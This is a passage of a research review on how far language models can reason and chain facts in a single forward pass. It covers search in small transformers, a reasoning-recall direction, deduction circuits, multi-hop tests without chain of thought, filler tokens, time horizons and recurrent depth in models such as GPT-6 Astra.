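In these tasks, the prompt makes clear which rule to apply. In other problems, several rules often apply but only some lead to the goal. Suppose that mammals have fur, mammals are warm-blooded, animals with fur shed, and warm-blooded animals can shiver. To prove that Alice, a mammal, can shiver, a model must first infer that she is warm-blooded. It could also infer that she has fur, but that would only show that she sheds. The model can tell which inference it needs only by looking ahead.

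A proof can be represented as a path through a graph in which each point is a statement and each arrow is an if-then rule. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the next point on the path from a start to a goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search to find the goal.

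Accuracy depended heavily on the training data. In graphs drawn at random, the goal is usually one or two steps away. A six-layer model trained on 883 million such examples was right 93 percent of the time at a lookahead of four but only 26 percent at five. A model trained on equal numbers of examples at every lookahead was almost perfect up to 20, the maximum for its input. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, scored 96 percent at 14 but about 50 percent from 17 onwards.

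The successful models search from all points at once. The vector for each point stores the set of points that can be reached from it. If the vector for "mammal" includes "warm-blooded", and the vector for "warm-blooded" includes "can shiver", the next layer can merge the two sets, so that "mammal" also includes "can shiver". The sets can double in size at each layer, so a model doesn't need one layer per step, as the work on depth limits also found. Saparov and colleagues found this method in 92 to 99 percent of the examples they analysed in their best model, depending on the lookahead, and in at most 5 percent in an untrained one.

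With the same amount of training, the share of runs in which an eight-layer model learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size rose to 50 points. Bigger models did not help. On graphs of up to 31 points, models with 60 million parameters needed about as many examples as models with 1 million. Rewriting the graphs as English sentences gave similar results. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier, and a fixed number of layers was then enough, but models still struggled with larger graphs, and making them bigger still did not help.

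Saparov and colleagues suggest that future transformers will not learn to search with standard training, though they allow that much larger models might. Their experiments are better evidence about what small models learn from scratch than about what future transformers will learn. Current frontier models can solve far harder logic problems when they write out their steps, including recent proofs in complexity theory, but that doesn't show how far they can search in a single pass.

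### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

The strongest evidence for a linear account of reasoning comes from Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They collected questions that call for reasoning, such as maths problems, and questions that call for recall, such as naming a capital. For each layer, they averaged the model's vectors at the last token of the questions in each group and took the difference:

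r = average(h, reasoning questions) − average(h, recall questions)

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and question formats. In LLaMA 3 8B, a question's position along it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needs. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers used the same ratings to sort some of the questions into the two groups.

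They then shifted the model's vectors along the direction:

h_new = h + αr

A positive α moves the model towards reasoning and a negative one towards recall. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift on two sets of reasoning questions and one set of recall questions (PopQA).

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning part | GSM8K | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 24.2% → 33.5% | 49.0% → 53.1% | 33.4% → 35.6% |
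| Gemma 2 9B | 29.2% → 44.7% | 61.9% → 63.5% | 29.2% → 30.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.8% → 21.7% | 35.1% → 36.2% | 30.1% → 30.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 11.3% → 16.5% | 11.5% → 12.3% | 19.2% → 20.1% |

The shift affects behaviour, although most gains outside MMLU-Pro were small. Hong and colleagues chose the sign of α by the type of task and tuned its size on separate questions. They also report that accuracy rose from 0 to 21 percent on 184 questions where the model's position along the direction didn't match the rating, but they had selected questions the model got wrong, so accuracy could only rise.

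These results are compatible with the circuit studies because the direction selects a mode of processing without describing the processing itself. The vector r is the same for every question. It doesn't depend on whether a rule uses "or" or "and", or on whether A is true, so it can't determine whether a proof should begin with A or B. That information is in h, and the layers above still have to compute the answer from it.

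The small logic model from *A Implies B* shows the difference. One direction in layer 2 signals to layer 3 which type of chain the question concerns. When researchers subtracted it on questions about the simple chain, the model gave the right first letter for the other chain. When they added it on questions about the chain with the operator, layer 3 put over 95 percent of its attention on the question's variable. But the model then failed to give the right letter for the simple chain over 90 percent of the time, because the earlier layers had not put that chain's answer at that position.

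Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, make the related claim that recall and reasoning depend on different components. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling the components they linked to recall lowered recall accuracy by 15 percent and reasoning accuracy by 2 percent. Disabling those they linked to reasoning lowered recall accuracy by 3 percent and reasoning accuracy by 14 percent. These results are too little evidence for two separate systems. The test had only 30 questions of each kind, so the larger drops amount to four or five questions and the smaller ones to about one or less. The paper's summary also places recall in early layers and reasoning in late ones, but its cross-validated results list layers 17, 19 and 25 for recall and layers 1, 2 and 18 for reasoning.

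### From templates to free text

Circuit studies use templates because patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in one place and match token for token everywhere else. Ordinary arguments vary too much for this. Two studies from 2026 test how far the findings extend beyond a single template.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families on 11 logical rules. The models had to answer "True" or "False" immediately. The researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with averages, one layer at a time. The facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order was the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt. On harder rules, the models tended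 to rely more on the tokens that state the facts, even in late layers.

The heads were less consistent across models. Chen and colleagues grouped them by role and removed one group at a time. In Qwen3, this did far more damage than removing other heads. In Mistral 7B, removing heads outside the groups also did severe damage. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy started at only 60 to 69 percent and fell to about the same level whichever group they removed. The main analysis covers only prompts that a model answered correctly in both the original and the altered version, so it doesn't explain failures.

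Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied five models as they wrote out deductions. In each step, the models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another and choosing a rule. For each of these decisions, patching about 3 percent of the attention heads into a run on an altered prompt restored most of the model's normal preference. Heads in earlier layers read the facts and rules from the prompt, and this function was more widely distributed.

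The researchers used artificial problems to find these heads, then removed some of them, again about 3 percent of the total, and tested the models on two established benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter. Phi-4's accuracy fell to 35 and 41 percent, close to chance, while removing random heads did much less harm. The models could still write steps in the right format, but the steps no longer followed from the premises.

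After Nguyen and colleagues removed attention heads that read the premises and others that make decisions, accuracy on ProntoQA with ordinary chain-of-thought prompts fell almost to zero. Guessing between true and false would score higher, so the models had probably lost more than the ability to apply rules. In one failed answer, the model could no longer use the information in the prompt. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell, though less. Nguyen and colleagues note that setting heads to zero can itself disrupt a model.

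The heads therefore matter for problems other than those used to find them. But in both benchmarks, programs generate the sentences from fixed patterns and every rule is explicit. In free text, a model may first have to recognise that a sentence expresses a rule, or supply a premise that the writer left out. Nguyen and colleagues warn that their findings may not fully extend to such text.

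## Tests of deployed models that must answer without written reasoning

Circuit studies need access to a model's internal vectors, which companies rarely give outsiders for the most capable models. Outsiders can still ask these models questions that chain several facts, have them answer without written reasoning, and count how often they are right. In 2024, even the best models chained facts reliably only through certain kinds of bridge entity. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer some questions that chained four or five facts.

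### Countries and years as bridge entities

SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"), a 2024 dataset, was an early attempt to separate chaining facts from recalling memorised answers. It leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training text, such as "Space Needle" and "Washington". It also leaves out questions that a model could answer by guessing or by matching part of the question.

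The best models chained the facts 80 percent of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5 percent of the time when it was a year. This may be because ordinary text contains many sentences about each country, whereas a year is usually a detail in a sentence about something else. A model would then get much more practice at looking up facts about countries, which would fit the results of the training experiments.

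### Two, three and four hops

In January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on chains of facts linked mostly by numbers. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. In other questions, a number identifies a US state by the order in which it joined the union, or an award winner by year. Further hops lead to the state's flower or the winner's date of birth.

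The design makes shortcuts unlikely. Few texts connect Tesla's age with radon, and always giving the most common answer to a type of question would be right less than 5 percent of the time. Greenblatt also left out steps that hardly need a lookup, such as getting from "17th US president" to Andrew Johnson. Missing knowledge explains few of the errors in the one model checked for it, Claude Opus 4.5, which correctly answered 99.7 percent of the single-hop questions and, when it could reason in writing, 96.8 percent of the full questions.

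Without written reasoning, the scores were much lower:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

Filler tokens are tokens without useful content, here the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. If the fourth hop had reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by the same proportion as the third, it would still have scored about 19 percent. The sharper drop could mean that the model can do only a few lookups in sequence, but this is uncertain because the four-hop questions also combine different types of fact.

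Hidden reasoning could have inflated the Gemini scores, because users can't turn off that model's reasoning. To prevent this, Greenblatt started the model's reply for it, limited the reply to 20 tokens, and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. He put the chance that hidden reasoning had still greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent.

Scores also depend on the choice of facts. On a set of two-hop questions about better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52 percent, up from 31, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 53 percent, down from 60.

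A related test suggests that the main difficulty is having to do lookups in sequence, rather than the number of lookups. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number plus someone's age at death, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0 percent. Neither lookup depends on the other, so a model can do both at once. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, accuracy fell to 7.3 percent for Opus 4.5 and 36.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. The extra step only requires recalling an easy fact, but the model can't look it up until it has the sum.

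These results also settled a prediction the researcher Leo Gao made in January 2023, that language models would go on struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. He proposed two test questions. The easier one was to give the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, and Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder one was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro got it right 80 percent of the time with filler tokens and 20 percent without, and Opus 4.5 never did.

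### The same chains with the facts in the prompt

Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, such as a list of a prize's winners by year. When the prompt repeated the problem and the tables, the model correctly answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. On two-hop questions that relied on its memory, it had scored lower than Opus 4, which answered 31 percent correctly.

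Repeating the prompt may help because it gets around the problem of prompt order. Every token in the second copy can attend to the question and to anything the model computed on the first copy. The theorems about facts stated in the prompt depend on prompt order.

The contrast is evidence against a general inability to chain facts in one pass. With the tables in the prompt, attention can find each fact by matching words, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it from its weights. Opus 4.5 therefore had enough layers for three dependent steps of this kind, and its difficulty with remembered facts is retrieving them at the right point in the chain.

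### What models compute over filler tokens

It isn't obvious why filler tokens help. In an ordinary transformer, information passed to later tokens can be used only in higher layers. If "86" first becomes available in layer 20, no later filler token can use it in layer 10. Filler tokens add positions for computation but no sequential layers, so they would make no difference in the toy model of layer order.

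Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied the effect in two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised accuracy on all four types of problem they tried:

| Problem | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last letter of a described name, such as the capital of an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Sum of two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
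| Linked equations stated in the prompt | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |
| A fact plus a given number | 54% → 72% | – |

Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled sequences helped less, and filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the filler tokens must attend to the question. A Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters gained four points on the letter problems but nothing on the sums, so the effect is not universal.

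The logit lens showed where DeepSeek V3 held each value while adding two numerical facts. The first fact appeared at the early filler tokens, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts usually still appeared but the correct sum didn't, which indicates that the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

To test whether the model used these values, the team replaced what later tokens read from the filler positions with the corresponding data from a different question. On problems with one fact and 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking and became the model's answer in 13 percent of cases. On problems with two facts, replacing the data at only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable had 93 percent of the effect of replacing it at all the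 filler positions.

The filler positions therefore carry information that affects the answer, but they don't work like a written chain of thought. On the linked equations, the intermediate values appeared across the layers in the same order with and without filler, but with filler they were spread over more positions. This suggests that filler gives the model more room for its ordinary single-pass computation. The comparison used only one type of problem, and only the letter problems are close to a two-hop question. Brauer and colleagues' method requires a model's internal vectors, so it can't show whether Gemini 3 Pro uses filler in the same way.

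### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026, Subramani compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts. Each model gave 540 answers, at least 20 per prompt. Both models were instructed to give the answer as their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any answer. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. The full version starts from the city where Albert Einstein was born and asks for the longest river through it, the national capital furthest downstream on that river, and the inventor who gave that capital's airport its name. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The shorter versions supply one or more of the early steps:

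| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy fell by two thirds when it had to supply the fact that Einstein was born in Ulm, which is not obscure, so the length of the chain seems to matter in itself. The Danube and Ulm versions differed by only four answers out of 50, which could be chance.

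Guessing may also account for some of the right answers. Most surnames have four to ten letters, so only about seven elements are likely, and a random guess among them would be right about one time in seven. Astra's 20 percent on the longest version (four of 20 answers) is not clearly better than that.

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops, including at least one fairly rare fact, and Sol's at two to three. These are impressions from a small, informal test, and Subramani picked the published examples because they were instructive. The questions were new, so the answers are unlikely to have been in Astra's training data. Astra's limit can't be compared directly with the four-hop failures in Greenblatt's test, because the questions differ.

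Astra also outperformed GPT-5.5 on n-hop lookup, a larger set of 1,000 questions. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra answered all of them correctly, including those with ten hops, while GPT-5.5 answered 63 percent. The name suggests that the facts are in the prompt. If so, the result extends what Opus 4.5 could do with tables but is little evidence about recall.

None of these tests includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, which are newer.

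### Time horizons

Counting hops works only for questions that divide neatly into lookups. A broader measure is the time horizon without chain of thought, which is how long people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff estimated this horizon for 14 models on 43 benchmarks, from mathematics to coding, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (June 2026). For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of human solving time, and took the horizon to be the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

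GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, up from GPT-2's in 2019 after doubling roughly every year. Ward and colleagues projected that the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier put Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on mathematics alone, with a doubling time of nine months.

Astra probably passed the first of these figures within months. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and 1 hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes, and notes that the UK's AI Security Institute got a figure of 30 minutes on mathematics.

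The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail at tasks that take people two hours or more. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks in this test, so the tasks were too easy to show where its success rate drops to half. The unadjusted data gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and counted them all as failures, which lowered the horizon to 19 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well succeed at about half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and that the data support only a horizon of more than about 8 minutes.

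A long horizon also doesn't mean that a model can follow a long chain of facts. Subramani estimates that someone who knew the facts would need less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. Among the benchmarks that allowed a separate estimate, Astra's horizon ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for judging whether another AI's actions were harmful. An average over such different tasks is a better measure of overall progress than of the ability to chain facts.

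### Recurrent depth in deployed models

Astra may owe some of its improvement to recurrent depth. The recurrent-depth model that Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* repeats a block of layers as many times as the user chooses. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two models with public weights that already use a fixed number of passes. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times.

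The evidence about Astra is less direct. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, writes that the technique covers part of the architecture, and that OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use. OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks Astra probably does use looped layers, but notes that this statement doesn't confirm it, because a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit.

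Subramani suspects that looping explains much of the gain. Even a few extra passes give the model another chance to use facts stored in its early layers, and a full internal vector can carry more information into the next pass than a single written token. The toy model of layer order supports this.

Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *An Alien Mind*, instead credits better pretraining with making models much more capable without written reasoning. Subramani objects that this doesn't explain what lets the model do more lookups in sequence. Raschka also mainly credits better training methods and data, and thinks looping helps only a little. One study he describes estimates that a looped model needs 7 to 18 percent less training compute than a conventional one to predict text equally well. This modest gain is in predicting text, which is a different task from chaining facts.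 In another study he describes, looping barely changed how much a model could memorise but improved its multi-step mathematics.

The stated depth may not determine how much sequential computation Astra can do. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* considers a looped model that saves memory by letting later passes overwrite what earlier passes stored for attention. Suppose each token gets ten passes but the model has room to store only five. The sixth pass overwrites the first, so the next token's first pass can read the result of the previous token's sixth. Because later results can feed into an early pass at each new token, the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. OpenAI has not said how Astra stores this information, so the argument shows only that a limit on passes per token does not necessarily limit the whole computation.

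The same post tested OpenAI's models on long chains of arithmetic in which each step uses earlier results. Astra could handle chains about four times as long as Sol could, and seven times as long as GPT-4 could, before its success rate fell to half. The post then found that Astra could sometimes predict the result from statistical patterns without doing every step. In new versions that made these shortcuts harder, all the models did worse, but Astra's lead was still about threefold. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 could not be tested because Anthropic's systems blocked the requests.

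A sevenfold increase over GPT-4 with at most twice the depth means depth is a poor guide to how many steps a model can complete. The increase may not be due to looping, because training also changed a great deal between the two models. Isolating the effect of looping would require two models of Astra's size that differ only in whether they loop. The closest comparison comes from the small models trained on invented facts, and looping helped in only some of those experiments.

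### What the scores can and cannot establish

The scores are good evidence that large models chain facts in a single pass. Training text can't contain the answers to most possible questions that combine a person's age with an atomic number, and Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60 percent is far above chance. This evidence concerns facts learned in pretraining, not newly taught facts like those Balesni and colleagues tested.

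The scores even count against the strictest version of the localised account. When each fact is stored only once, in a random layer, the toy model stays below 50 percent on two-hop chains, even with filler tokens. A score of 60 percent therefore suggests that the model stores several copies of the facts, that training has put them in a useful order, or that the model can reuse its layers. Google has not published enough about Gemini 3 Pro's design to tell which of these explanations applies.

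A right answer also doesn't show that the model took every step. In the airport question, a model might narrow the options to inventors with an airport named after them and pick the best-known one, without working out the river or the capital. Subramani thinks such shortcuts are unlikely for most of the questions but doesn't rule them out.

Wrong answers are equally hard to interpret without access to a model's internals. Brauer and colleagues could see inside DeepSeek V3 that the model had recalled both numbers but failed to add them. In a closed model, the same mistake could occur because the model never retrieved a fact, because the bridge entity appeared too late, or because the bridge entity was in a form that later layers couldn't use.
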